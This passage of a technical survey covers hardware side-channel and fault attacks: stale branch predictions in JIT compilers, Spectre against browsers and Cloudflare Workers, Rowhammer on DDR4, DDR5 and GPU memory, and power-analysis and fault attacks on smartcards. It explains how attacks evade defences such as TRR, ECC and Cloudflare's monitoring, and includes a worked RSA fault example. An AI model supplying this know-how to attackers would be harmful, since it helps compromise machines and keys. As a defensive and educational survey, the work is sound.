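Just-in-time (JIT) compilers create another gap. They turn a program into machine code while it runs, store that code in memory, and reuse the memory when the code is no longer needed. Web browsers compile JavaScript this way, and Linux does the same with cBPF programs. When the code changes, the processor makes sure it executes the new instructions, but it may keep predictions learned from the old ones.

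VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) exploits these stale predictions. In Linux, the attacker loads and runs a cBPF program, and the branch predictor records its starting address. The attacker then removes the program and loads another into the same memory. At the next jump, the processor speculatively executes from the old starting address, which now falls in the middle of the new program. Instructions on Intel and AMD processors vary in length, so the bytes of a harmless constant can decode as different instructions when the processor starts partway through the original one. The attacker chooses constants that form a disclosure gadget when decoded this way.

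Linux can prevent this by disguising constants in compiled cBPF code, but the option is off by default. VUSec got past it anyway by hiding the gadget in the distances of jump instructions. The complete exploit read 8 bytes per second from a modern Intel machine. It followed the kernel's list of running programs to the one checking the root password and copied the password hash from its memory. According to OpenNET's *BTR* (2026), this took three to five minutes on Ubuntu 24.04 with default settings.

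VUSec's results for other JIT compilers were less complete. In Firefox, stale predictions survived, and VUSec estimated a leak of tens of bytes per second, but a browser exploit would need further work. Oracle's GraalVM can run untrusted plugins in a sandbox. The attack could in principle skip the instruction that keeps memory accesses inside the sandbox, but the engine's own activity erased the predictions before VUSec could use them.

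Processor vendors replied that software should use existing defences to prevent the attack. Linux now flushes the branch predictor on all cores when a new cBPF program reuses memory from an earlier one. The kernel skips this flush if it already starts cBPF programs through a retpoline, a defence from 2018 that still works here. Oracle now randomises where GraalVM puts its compiled code, which makes stale predictions harder to reuse but does not remove them.

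The fix entered the Linux kernel in early July 2026, and on 29 July Gupta (2026) told Linux distributors in *Backports available* where to find versions for older kernels. VUSec published its exploit on 30 September. Red Hat released its first fixes on 12 October, according to the log in its *CVE-2026-64507 kernel* (2026). Red Hat's customers were therefore exposed to a public exploit for at least twelve days, although the fix had existed for three months.

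### Running strangers' code in one process

A web browser runs code from every site its user visits. If two sites share a process, only the JavaScript engine's checks keep one site's scripts from reading the other's data, and a mispredicted branch can bypass those checks. In 2019, Google engineers working on Chrome's JavaScript engine argued that software alone cannot contain Spectre. They had tried to protect the engine with extra instructions, but these slowed it down and did not stop every attack. They concluded that untrusted code could in effect read everything in its own process, so secrets had to be kept in a different one.

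Browsers had already made their clocks less precise in 2018, since a cache attack needs to measure differences of nanoseconds. The Google engineers considered this insufficient because an attacker can amplify a small difference until a coarse clock detects it. Chrome's main defence became site isolation, which puts pages from different sites in separate processes. A script can still misuse branch prediction, but it can read only data from its own site. According to VUSec, Firefox has not fully deployed site isolation, so a malicious page may be able to read data from other tabs. Mozilla considers completing site isolation the priority in its response to Branch Target Reuse.

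Cloudflare took a different approach with Workers, a service that runs customers' JavaScript programs on servers around the world. Tens of thousands of customers share a process, which keeps memory use low and lets programs start quickly. To make cache timing harder, Workers freezes a program's clock while it computes and prevents it from running several threads, which it could use to build its own clock. Cloudflare's documentation page *Security model* described this design as resistant to "the entire range of Spectre-style attacks".

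A program can still get the time from a remote server. In 2021, *Robust and Scalable Process Isolation* described an attack that used this method to leak two bits per minute, under conditions Cloudflare called ideal. In response, Cloudflare began monitoring programs for signs of an attack and moving suspicious ones into separate processes.

Schwarzl and Pedersen, in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, describe an attack on the production service, based on research from 2024 and early 2025. The attack leaked 12 bits per second, 360 times the 2021 rate, with more than 99% accuracy. A 256-bit key would take about 21 seconds to leak, instead of more than two hours. They attacked only programs they controlled, and stole a login token they had placed there.

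The attacker's program sent a request to the victim's, and the scheduler usually started the victim in the same process. The processor then mispredicted a type check, read a chosen bit of the victim's memory, and loaded one of two cache lines depending on the bit's value. A cache hit was only a few nanoseconds faster than a miss, while the remote clock was off by microseconds or even milliseconds. The attackers therefore used an access pattern that exploited how the innermost cache chooses which line to replace, so that the presence of a single line caused a long series of further misses. They repeated this pattern until the total delay was large enough to measure remotely.

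Each repetition needed a wrong prediction, which required uncached data. Clearing the cache with eviction sets would have been slow, so the attackers created far more objects than the cache could hold and used a random one each time. With 64 megabytes of objects and a 256-kilobyte cache, the chance that a given line was already cached was at most 1 in 256.

Cloudflare's monitoring missed the attack for two reasons. It acted only after a program had finished, but the attacker kept its program running for hours by sending it regular messages. It also compared mispredicted branches with another measure of processor activity. Constant network traffic to the remote clock inflated that measure, so the program looked like an ordinary one that communicated a lot.

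Cloudflare changed the monitoring so that it no longer waits for a program to finish, and removed many of the raw pointers that the type-confusion attack relied on. In September 2025, it began using memory protection keys, a processor feature that lets a process lock parts of its own memory. Schwarzl and Pedersen say that the keys block the reads their attack used, but do not consider any of the changes a complete defence. Because Intel and AMD processors have only 16 keys, many customers in a process must share one. In 2018, Canella and colleagues found that some Intel processors did not enforce the keys during transient execution.

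The Workers attack supports Google's argument against relying on clocks and checks within one process. Process isolation, including site isolation, has held up better, but it depends on the kernel flushing the branch predictor when it switches processes, so that one process can't train another's branches. *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (Wikner, 2024) showed that a microcode bug in Intel's Golden Cove and Raptor Cove cores left some return predictions in place after the flush, and demonstrated an attack from one process on another. Intel has since fixed the microcode.

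## Rowhammer: bit flips from ordinary memory accesses

Rowhammer lets a program change data it should not be able to access, whereas attacks on caches and branch predictors reveal such data. The program reads its own memory at a very high rate, which disturbs the electrical charge in neighbouring memory cells until some of them change value. Permission checks do not prevent this, because the program reads only addresses it is allowed to read. Researchers described the effect in 2014. Memory makers have since built defences into their chips, but researchers have still flipped bits in DDR4 and DDR5, the last two generations of main memory, and in the memory of graphics cards.

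### Why opening one row disturbs another

Main memory consists of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) chips. Each memory cell stores one bit as charge in a capacitor, and a transistor connects the capacitor to the circuits that read it. The cells form rows, and the rows form banks, which may have 131,072 rows each. All the transistors in a row share one wire, the wordline. To read even a single byte, the memory controller, usually part of the processor, activates, or opens, the whole row by putting a voltage on its wordline. The controller must close that row before it can open another in the same bank.

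Charge leaks out of DRAM cells, so the memory controller must refresh every row regularly. In DDR5, it issues a refresh command every 3.9 microseconds and refreshes each row at least once every 32 milliseconds. Two activations in the same bank must be at least 46 nanoseconds apart. According to *From Fleet to Lab* (Taneja and Qureshi, 2026), an attacker can fit at most 620,000 activations into one bank between two refreshes of a row.

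*Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) traces the disturbance to electrons that move between rows. While a row is open, defects in the silicon near its wordline capture electrons. When the row closes, the defects release them, and some drift into a cell of the next row. If enough electrons reach the cell, they turn a stored 1 into a 0. In other cells, the open row's wordline pulls electrons out, and not all of them return when the row closes, which turns a 0 into a 1. Because of how chips arrange their cells, each row has the first effect on half the cells of its neighbour and the second on the other half.

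A single activation moves very little charge, and the next refresh restores it, so Rowhammer works only if the attacker fits enough activations between two refreshes of the victim row. Alternating between the rows on both sides of the victim takes far fewer activations than using one side. RowPress, a related effect, comes from keeping a row open for a long time and needs even fewer activations.

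The physics is not completely settled. Earlier device models predicted that hammering from both sides would turn 1s into 0s and suppress the opposite change, but tests on real chips consistently found both. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* resolved the conflict with simulations that account for a cell's different distances from the two wordlines and the uneven spread of the defects. It also found that the number of bits that flip under heavy hammering, though quick to measure, is a poor guide to how few activations cause the first flip, which is the number needed to design a defence.

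Ordinary programs rarely flip bits, because the cache serves repeated reads of the same address without accessing DRAM. An attacker removes the data from the cache between reads so that each read reaches DRAM, for instance with the flush instruction that Flush+Reload uses. In *SoK*, a survey of 48 hardware defences, Kim, Baek and colleagues (2025) note that even harmless programs can now cause flips under special circumstances.

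### From one flipped bit to control of the machine

The most direct target is a page table, which only the kernel may change. Each entry contains the number of a page of physical memory. Suppose an entry in a program's page table points to page 5,000, and Rowhammer flips the bit worth 1,024 in that number. The entry now points to page 6,024, which the program can read and write. If that page holds another page table, the program can edit it to give itself access to any page in the machine, including the kernel's.

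An attacker can't choose which cells are weak, so the usual method, as described in Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*, is to find cells that flip reliably and then induce the operating system or another program to keep something important in them. Besides page tables, an attacker can target the code of `sudo`, the Unix program that grants administrator rights, where a flip can make it skip a check. Another target is the list of public keys that a virtual machine accepts for remote login. An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes, which is hard to factor. A flip usually turns it into a number with smaller factors, and an attacker who finds them can compute a matching private key.

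Some defences allow bits to flip but try to keep the flips away from anything valuable. Brasser, Davi and colleagues (2016), in *CAn't Touch This*, proposed two that need no new hardware. In one, the software that starts the computer disables memory known to contain weak cells. In the other, the kernel's memory allocator keeps kernel data physically apart from ordinary programs' data, so a program that hammers its own rows cannot reach a page table. This separation does not by itself protect one program from another. Kim and colleagues consider such defences effective and easy to deploy but limited in scope.

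### Thresholds

The Rowhammer threshold is the number of activations needed to flip a bit. It fell from about 140,000 in 2014 to 4,800 in 2020 as manufacturers made cells smaller and packed them closer together. The two figures are not quite comparable because the 2014 figure counts activations of a single neighbouring row, while the 2020 figure counts activations of each of two neighbours, or 9,600 in total. An attacker with 620,000 activations available has more than 60 times that total.

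The number of activations needed to flip a bit seems to have stopped falling for now. Taneja and Qureshi report that thresholds measured on DDR5 have stayed between 5,000 and 12,000 activations per side. In a doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich, *System-level Evaluation of Advanced Rowhammer Attacks on Deployed Mitigations*, Jattke (2025) tested two DDR5 modules and found their cells about as vulnerable as those of DDR4, although experts had predicted that they would be more vulnerable.

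Researchers disagree about how low a threshold defences should be designed to handle. Microsoft engineers who designed a defence for the company's servers wrote that the memory industry does not expect thresholds below a few thousand. Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026) design for thresholds of 500 and 250 in *Loaded Dice*. The overhead of protection often rises faster than the threshold falls, so a defence that is practical at 3,000 may be impractical at 250.

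### Target row refresh and how attackers evade it

Starting with DDR4, memory manufacturers added target row refresh (TRR) to their chips. TRR is designed to detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, using some of the time set aside for regular refreshes. Manufacturers do not disclose how it works.

TRR typically tracks too few rows to catch every row an attacker could hammer. Suppose a tracker must catch every row that reaches 3,000 activations. It has to act at 1,500, because it periodically clears its counters and an attacker can hammer a row just before and just after they are cleared. With 620,000 activations available, at most 620,000 / 1,500, or about 413, rows can reach 1,500, so a tracker needs about 413 entries for each bank to never miss one. According to Woo and colleagues, TRR typically has between 4 and 28.

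TRRespass, an attack from 2020, hammered many rows at once so that the tracker lost count of some of them. It activated every row the same number of times, including decoys used only to occupy the tracker. Attacks of this kind worked on roughly a third of DDR4 devices. Blacksmith (Jattke and others, 2022) varied how often and when it activated each row. It activated the rows next to the victim far more than the decoys, but the tracker still failed to detect them. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Blacksmith flipped up to 550,000 bits per gigabyte of DDR4. That is about two for every 4,096-byte page, so disabling all weak memory, as Brasser and colleagues had proposed, could leave a computer with very little.

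### What changed with DDR5

DDR5 introduced refresh management (RFM). The memory controller counts the activations in each bank and, when the count reaches a limit, sends the chip a command that gives it time to refresh threatened rows. The chip no longer has to fit all its protective work into regular refreshes, but the scheme depends on both the processor and the memory, which different companies make.

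In *McSee*, Jattke, Marazzi and colleagues (2025) checked whether memory controllers send refresh management (RFM) commands. They connected a high-frequency oscilloscope to the wires between processor and memory and decoded the commands sent over them. None of the Intel and AMD processors they tested ever sent an RFM command, although a third of the DDR5 devices in their collection needed it for proper protection. In 2024, AMD had listed processors whose memory controllers support RFM, but a controller can support a command without using it. Instead of sending RFM commands, Intel's controllers inserted extra activations to protect threatened rows.

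DDR5 nevertheless seemed much harder to attack. Jattke (2024) reported the first known DDR5 bit flips, but on only one of ten modules. DDR5's TRR had improved. In DDR4, an attacker could find moments when the chip was not sampling activations and repeat a short pattern around them. DDR5 has fewer such moments, and they are spread over many refresh intervals. A pattern has to stay synchronized with thousands of refresh commands, and if it misses one, it hammers at the wrong moments from then on.

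*Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that detects a missed refresh and corrects its own timing. It flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 modules tested, which SK Hynix had produced between 2021 and 2024. On an ordinary desktop computer with default settings, the attack gained root access, the highest level of control, in as little as 109 seconds. According to Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities*, flips suitable for attacking page tables appeared on every module, those suitable for attacking another virtual machine's RSA keys on 73%, and those suitable for attacking `sudo` on 33%.

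The increase from one module in ten to 15 out of 15 came from a better understanding of TRR, not from weaker chips. Google, which worked with the ETH Zurich team, concluded that an analyst who understands how TRR works can construct patterns that bypass it. The result covers only one manufacturer's modules. SecurityWeek reports that the team left out other manufacturers because reverse engineering each one's TRR takes so much work, and that the team warned against assuming their modules are safe.

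### Protecting memory that is already in use

A processor vendor can often fix a leak with new microcode, but nobody can update the TRR logic in a memory chip after it is sold. The Phoenix researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), expect the affected modules to "remain vulnerable for many years". Taneja and Qureshi report that operators of very large data centres have begun to reuse modules from retired servers, so today's DDR5 may stay in service for more than a decade.

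The controller can still send refresh commands more often. Tripling the refresh rate, from one command every 3.9 microseconds to one every 1.3, stopped Phoenix on the test machines and slowed them by 8.4%. But each row still waits about 11 milliseconds between refreshes, long enough for some 150,000 activations in its bank, and hammering from both sides takes only 10,000 to 24,000 to flip bits. The extra commands probably help mainly by giving TRR three times as many chances to act, so an attacker who learned to evade it at the higher rate could flip bits again.

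Antipov (2026) reported in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки* that AMD's new firmware for desktop processors instead sets memory by default to Mixed Refresh Mode, which uses additional types of refresh. The 8.4% figure does not apply to this mode, and at the time nobody had published a measurement of its effect on performance. The update could cause crashes for some users who had tuned their memory for speed. They can return to the old mode, but they lose the extra protection. Antipov knew of no confirmed Rowhammer attack outside the laboratory, which makes the trade-off hard to justify to home computer owners.

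### Refreshing neighbours at random

A defence can work without identifying the attacker's rows. In PARA, a scheme from 2014, the memory controller refreshes a row's neighbours with a small probability p each time the row is activated. PARA stores no activation counts, so an attacker has no tracker to overflow.

Take a threshold of 3,000 activations per side and p = 1/150. One of the two neighbours of a victim row escapes 3,000 random choices in a row with probability

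(1 − 1/150)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻²⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹

Choosing either neighbour would refresh the victim row, so the attack succeeds only if both escape. The chance of that is the square of the chance that one escapes, about 4 in 10¹⁸. An attacker can try continuously, so Taneja and Qureshi set p to allow about one failure per 10,000 years in each bank. A server with 768 banks, all under constant attack, would then fail about once in 13 years.

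If the memory flipped at 1,500 activations per side and p stayed the same, an attack's chance of success would rise to e⁻²⁰, or 2 in a billion, about 500 million times higher. The controller must therefore raise p in proportion as thresholds fall, and each refresh takes time. DDR5 has a command that makes the chip refresh the neighbours of a given row, because the controller has no record of which rows are physically adjacent. The command occupies eight banks for 240 nanoseconds. At p = 1/150, a bank under constant use needs it about once every 150 × 46 = 6,900 nanoseconds. This takes up 3.5% of the bank's time if the eight banks share each command, or 28% if each bank needs its own.

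Memory chips can also make the random choice themselves. One design, MINT, picks one activation from each group and refreshes that row's neighbours at the end of the group. Woo and colleagues found that it slowed memory-intensive programs by 1.4% at a threshold of 1,000, where each group contains 48 activations. At a threshold of 250, the group shrinks to 11 and the slowdown rises to 17.5%, even when no attack is under way. Their own design, PrISM, also stores a sample of recent rows and requests an extra refresh if one recurs. A row that an attacker hammers constantly has a more than 98% chance of reappearing in this sample, whereas ordinary programs seldom trigger the extra refresh. In simulation, PrISM's average slowdown at a threshold of 250 was 1.5%, compared with 10.7% for MINT.

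### Counting every activation

Per-row activation counting (PRAC), a recent addition to the DDR5 standard, keeps an exact count for every row instead of relying on chance. Each time the chip closes a row, it adds one to that row's counter. When a counter reaches a set limit, the chip alerts the memory controller, which pauses normal traffic while the chip refreshes the threatened rows. Because every row is counted, attackers can't use decoy rows to hide the ones they are hammering. Woo and colleagues cite designs that remain secure at thresholds below 100 activations. However, other programs can detect the pauses, which creates a new timing leak.

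PRAC slows memory down because the chip has to update a counter at every activation, whether or not anyone is attacking. Closing a row takes 36 nanoseconds instead of 16. Taneja and Qureshi put the average slowdown at about 8.4%. In simulations by Woo and colleagues, the slowdown was 2.2% for memory running at 3,200 million transfers per second and 14% at 8,000. Samsung also estimated early on that the counters and their circuitry would enlarge the core of the chip by about 9%, which matters because memory makers compete on price.

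The Phoenix researchers think future memory must use an exact method such as PRAC, and Google, which helped write the standard, calls PRAC a reliable way to address Rowhammer. But PRAC is optional in DDR5, and Google says current DDR5 systems lack it. Woo and colleagues expect wider adoption only with DDR6, which may require it.

### Microsoft's Sigries and its critics

The memory controller can also count exactly, which works with modules already on the market. This is difficult because the controller must search about 400 entries per bank at every activation. Microsoft's Sigries, deployed in the Azure Cobalt 200 cloud server processor, divides each bank into sub-banks and gives each a tracker with a few dozen entries. Ordinary programs do not overflow these trackers, so they run at full speed. If a program does overflow one, that sub-bank switches to PARA for several minutes.

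Sigries is weaker just after a sub-bank switches to PARA, because a row may already have used up half its allowance of activations, leaving PARA fewer chances to catch it. Sigries allows this exposure but limits it to one hour per year for each sub-bank. A year has 8,760 hours, so a sub-bank that switches to PARA must keep using it for at least 8,760 refresh periods of 32 milliseconds, or a little under five minutes.

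Taneja and Qureshi found two problems with this reasoning. One is that switching back from PARA to the tracker is also unsafe. At a threshold of 3,000, PARA may let a row reach 2,500 activations without a refresh. The tracker then starts counting from zero and allows another 1,500, for a total of 4,000. Sigries' designers had considered this switch always safe because they analysed each mode as if every row entered it with no prior activations.

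They also objected to a limit that applies to each sub-bank separately. They estimated that a Cobalt 200 has 6,144 sub-banks (12 memory channels, with 64 banks per channel and eight sub-banks per bank). An attacker who hammers a different sub-bank in each refresh period finds one in its weak moment in 6,144 of every 8,760 periods, or 70% of the time.

PARA's chance of failure in such a period depends on how many activations remain for it. With 1,500 left, PARA catches a row ten times on average and misses it entirely with probability e⁻¹⁰. With 150 left, it catches the row once on average and misses it entirely 37% of the time. Averaging over the possible numbers of remaining activations, Taneja and Qureshi obtained a 4.2% chance of failure per weak period. An attacker would need 24 weak periods on average, or 34 periods in all. These take about one second, compared with the 13 years that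 PARA alone would last.

The result comes from a calculation, not an attack on a real server. Microsoft has not published Sigries' settings, so Taneja and Qureshi inferred the probability, the size of the trackers and the length of the PARA phase from the published description. Sigries' designers did confirm to them that the one-hour limit applies to each sub-bank. A "failure" here means that both neighbours of a row pass 3,000 activations without a refresh. The DDR5 modules measured so far flip at 5,000 or more, so a failure would not necessarily flip a bit, but if Microsoft configured Sigries for a higher threshold, the same argument applies at that threshold. Making the PARA phase ten times longer would raise the time to failure only to about ten seconds, so its exact length matters little.

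Taneja and Qureshi's proposed replacement, FiRM, splits a single allowance between the two modes. Simple counters shared by groups of rows let a row accumulate up to 1,250 activations. Since the counters reset periodically, an attacker can use that amount twice, which leaves 500 of the 3,000. FiRM therefore starts its random phase with p = 20/500 = 1/25, six times the normal rate, and lowers it once no row can still carry activations over from before. Sharing a counter can make a row's count too high but never too low, so errors reduce speed but not security. FiRM needs 352 bytes per bank, compared with an estimated 864 for Sigries. It is still only a proposal, and like the analysis of Sigries, it leaves RowPress to a separate limit on how long rows may stay open.

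### Graphics cards

A graphics card has its own memory, which in many workstation cards is a type called GDDR6. Nobody had shown that Rowhammer worked on this memory until 2025. The table shows how many bits per gigabyte successive attacks flipped on the Nvidia RTX A6000, a card common in AI work. Lin and colleagues compiled the earlier figures from the papers that introduced each attack.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | What the attacker achieved |
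|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Made a machine-learning model less accurate |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the computer, with IOMMU protection off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the computer, with IOMMU protection on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the computer, with IOMMU protection off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the computer, with error correction on |

The IOMMU is hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card can access. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* explains how a team at the University of Toronto got around it. A bit flip in the page tables that a graphics card keeps in its own memory let an ordinary program read and write all of that memory, including data belonging to Nvidia's driver, which runs with high privileges on the main processor. The researchers then exploited previously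 unknown bugs in how the driver handled this data and obtained a root shell. The IOMMU did not prevent this because the driver itself acted on the corrupted data, and the card never accessed main memory that was off limits to it.

GPUThor causes far more flips by using the same idea as Blacksmith, activating the rows beside the victim more often than the decoys. Earlier attacks on graphics cards could not do this because the card merges repeated requests for the same data into a single activation. Lin and colleagues worked out when the card merges requests and arranged theirs so that it did not. They also found that the memory's TRR acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, whereas earlier attackers had assumed that it acts in every one. Each row beside the victim received up to 6.6 times as many activations per interval as in GPUHammer. An RTX A5000 was even more vulnerable than the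 A6000, with 377,552 flips per gigabyte.

### Why error correction stopped working

To counter Rowhammer, Nvidia mainly recommended turning on the card's error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits with the data. On these cards, ECC probably protects each 16-byte word with one extra byte. It corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two. If three or more flip, it may miss the error or change the wrong bit.

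ECC was a good defence while flips were rare, because two flips almost never landed in the same word, but it failed once attacks caused many more. If n flips fall at random among W words, about n²/(2W) pairs share a word, so doubling the flips quadruples the double errors. On the A5000, Lin and colleagues found 94,388 flips in a quarter of a gigabyte, which has about 16.8 million words. The formula predicts about 265 double errors, and they found 306. At GPUHammer's rate of 16 flips per gigabyte, the formula gives about a two-in-a-million chance of a double error in each gigabyte.

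With ECC on, the A6000 suffered an uncorrectable error about once an hour, which is enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt a service. Each error makes the card unusable until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud. The card also permanently replaces the damaged row with a spare, and after nine such errors in one bank it reports itself as defective.

Lin and colleagues also gained control of the machine with ECC on. ECC sometimes missed triple errors. Even when it detected an error, the attacker's program could use the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the card stopped the running programs. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that the attack ended with root access to the host computer. The researchers tested this only on the A6000, because their other cards belonged to a cloud provider that did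 not let them switch ECC on.

ECC has also failed to stop Rowhammer attacks in main memory. Lin and colleagues list earlier exploits against server modules with ECC in DDR3 and DDR4, and against the correction built into DDR5 chips, which Phoenix also overcame. Google's explanation is that engineers designed ECC to handle accidental errors, not an adversary who can choose which memory to stress. Google also says that encrypting memory does not solve the problem unless the system cryptographically checks that the data is unchanged, and that practical ways of doing this need more research. The GPUBreach team knew of no mitigation for consumer graphics cards without ECC.

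## Smartcards and secure elements: chips built to withstand their holder

A smartcard is a card with a small computer inside, such as a bank card or a phone's SIM. Manufacturers put similar chips, called secure elements, into passports, phones and the USB keys used to log in to websites. The chip stores a secret key and uses it on request, for example to approve a payment, but should never reveal it. The attacker may be a thief, or the rightful owner trying to make a copy. Someone who holds a smartcard can connect its power supply to an oscilloscope, change its voltage or shine a laser at it, whereas a Rowhammer attacker has to go through the memory's normal interface. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) explains that manufacturers therefore keep the hardware, software and communication simple, which gives an attacker less to work on and an auditor less to check.

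### Finding a key in power traces

A chip's transistors draw current when they switch, and the amount depends on the instruction and the data. An attacker can record this current by putting a small resistor in the card's power line and measuring the voltage across it. The recording of one operation is called a power trace. Sampling a one-millisecond encryption five million times per second gives a trace of 5,000 points. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun (1999), in *Differential Power Analysis*, noted that suitable equipment cost less than $400. On some processors, a program can take cruder power readings without a probe.

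Sometimes one trace is enough. If a chip's RSA code skips a multiplication for every 0 in the key, as GnuPG's did, and the multiplications stand out in the trace, the attacker can read the key from left to right. Constant-time code prevents this, but its steps still handle secret data, and a 1 draws slightly more or less current than a 0. Differential power analysis finds this small difference by combining many traces. Kocher and colleagues demonstrated it on DES, a widely used cipher at the time:

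1. The attacker records about 1,000 encryptions, along with the messages or the ciphertexts.
2. The attacker guesses six bits of the key. For each encryption, the guess predicts one bit that the chip must have handled along the way.
3. The attacker sorts the traces into two piles according to that bit, averages each pile and subtracts one average from the other.
4. If the guess is wrong, the sorting is close to random and the two averages are almost the same. If it is right, a spike appears at the moment when the chip handled the bit.

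One round of DES uses 48 of the key's 56 bits, in eight groups of six. Each group has only 64 possible values, so the attacker finds the 48 bits by testing 8 × 64 = 512 guesses, then tries the 256 possibilities for the remaining eight bits. In one measurement, the value of a single bit changed the current by about 40 microamperes, several times less than the ordinary variation at that point. The attacker does not need to know how the program works or when it uses the key, because the spike appears at that moment. Kocher and colleagues extracted keys from almost 50 products this way.

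### How many traces an attack needs

Nagpal (2024), in *Power Analysis Attacks*, a lecture at Graz University of Technology, explains the version now common for AES. For each of the 256 possible values of a key byte, the attacker calculates the result of the cipher's first table lookup and counts the 1s in it to predict the current. The attacker computes the correlation between these predictions and the measurements at every point of the trace. As traces accumulate, the correlation approaches zero for wrong guesses and some larger value ρ for the right one. Testing all sixteen bytes takes 4,096 guesses, compared with 2¹²⁸ for trying every key.

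The number of traces an attacker needs grows as 1/ρ². A correlation estimated from n traces is off by about 1/√n through chance alone, so the right guess stands out only when ρ is several times larger than this error. If ρ is 0.2, 700 traces reduce the error to about 0.04, one-fifth of ρ, which is small enough to pick out the right guess. If a defence reduces ρ to 0.02, the error must fall to about 0.004, which takes 70,000 traces.

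An attacker who owns a second chip of the same type and controls its key can do much better by recording that chip's current for each possible value and learning what to look for in the victim's traces. Kocher and colleagues reported that an automated form of this attack found DES keys in fewer than 15 traces from most smartcards.

### A single faulty signature

An attacker can also make the chip compute something wrong. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed in *On the importance of checking cryptographic protocols for faults* (1997) that one faulty RSA signature can reveal the whole private key.

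RSA's security depends on two secret primes, p and q, whose product N is public. To sign a message, many chips do the calculation once modulo p and once modulo q and then combine the two halves, which is faster than working modulo N. If a fault corrupts one half, the result is still correct modulo the other prime, and an attacker can use this to calculate that prime.

If p = 11 and q = 13, then N = 143. With a public exponent of 7, the correct signature of the message 2 is 63, because 63⁷ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 143. The chip builds 63 from two halves, 8 modulo 11 and 11 modulo 13. If a dip in the voltage changes the second half from 11 to 5, the chip outputs 96, and 96⁷ leaves a remainder of 112 instead of 2. The difference between 112 and 2 is 110, which is a multiple of 11 but not of 13. The greatest common divisor of 110 and 143 is therefore 11, which is p, and dividing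 143 by 11 gives q. Real primes have hundreds of digits, but a computer still finds a greatest common divisor almost instantly, whereas factoring N directly would be infeasible.

The 1997 analysis of random errors by Boneh and colleagues was theoretical, and the number of errors needed to expose a key varies with the scheme. For Schnorr's identification protocol, they estimated about 10,000 faulty runs. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a guide for evaluators from the EU cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists ways to cause faults, including running the chip outside its intended range of temperature, voltage or clock speed, or directing energy at one spot on it. Besides exposing keys, a fault can change the outcome of a check, such as whether the card accepts a login.

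### Countermeasures

A chip can defeat the RSA attack by verifying each signature before releasing it, which takes little time because the public exponent is usually small. More generally, it can do a calculation twice and compare the results. An attacker may respond by aiming a second fault at the comparison, so secure chips also have sensors for voltage, clock frequency, temperature and light. ENISA expects evaluators to consider attackers who disconnect a sensor or find conditions it does not cover.

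Designers can try to hide the signal from power analysis by shielding the chip, choosing operations that leak less, or adding noise and random delays. Kocher and colleagues pointed out that none of these measures reduces the signal to zero, so an attacker with enough traces still succeeds. Nagpal notes that doubling the variance of the noise only doubles the number of traces an attacker needs, so noise is as weak a defence here as it was against Kocher's timing attack.

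Masking is far more effective. The chip splits each secret value into random shares and computes on them separately. To protect 1011, for example, it might draw the random number 0110 and store 0110 and 1101, which XOR to 1011. Each share on its own is random, so its power use doesn't correlate with the secret. The attacker has to measure both shares in the same trace and combine the measurements, which also combines their noise.

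If the correlation for one share is ρ, the correlation for d shares combined is roughly ρᵈ, and the number of traces grows as 1/ρ²ᵈ. Each added share thus multiplies the attacker's work by 1/ρ². Continuing the example above and ignoring constant factors:

| Correlation for each share | No masking | Two shares | Three shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 700 traces | 17,500 | 437,500 |
| 0.02 | 70,000 traces | 175 million | 437.5 billion |

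At ten encryptions per second, 17,500 traces take half an hour and 175 million take more than six months. The noisier chip gains much more from the same number of shares. With no noise, ρ would be 1 and extra shares would add no protection, because the attacker could read every share from a single trace and reconstruct the secret. Lecture slides from UCLouvain, a Belgian university, treat masking as a way to amplify noise.

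The chip must also keep the shares separate. A register's power use can depend on how many of its bits change when a new value replaces an old one. If the chip writes the share 1101 over the share 0110, the changed bits form the pattern 1011, which is the secret, so an attacker again needs only one measurement per trace. Masking also adds computation, since multiplying two values that each have d shares takes d² smaller multiplications.

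Another approach is to limit how many traces an attacker can collect for one key. Kocher and colleagues suggested counting how often a chip uses a key, or regularly replacing the key with a scrambled version of itself. In the scheme Nagpal describes, the chip uses each key for only two encryptions, one of the data and one to produce the next key. Replacing keys this way suits ciphers whose two users can change keys in step. A signing key has to match a public key that other people already hold, so it usually stays the same for years.

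### What a Common Criteria certificate measures

Buyers cannot test these defences themselves, so they rely on certificates. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation, an accredited laboratory attacks the product and a public body reviews the results. The laboratory gives each successful attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge of the design, number of chips and equipment it required. It scores these factors twice, once for developing the attack and again for repeating it from written instructions. Equipment worth up to €10,000 counts as standard, and equipment worth more than €200,000 counts as bespoke.

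Thiebeauld (2015) rated an attack that extracts an AES key from a secure element by statistical analysis of traces:

| Factor | Developing the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | Critical secrets: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Chips needed | Fewer than ten: 0 | Fewer than ten: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
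| Sum | 17 | 9 |

The total is 26. Every attack the laboratory finds must score at least 31 for a chip to earn the highest rating, resistance to attackers with "high" potential, so this chip would fall one level short. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, lists the same thresholds. The current version of ENISA's rating rules took effect in December 2025.

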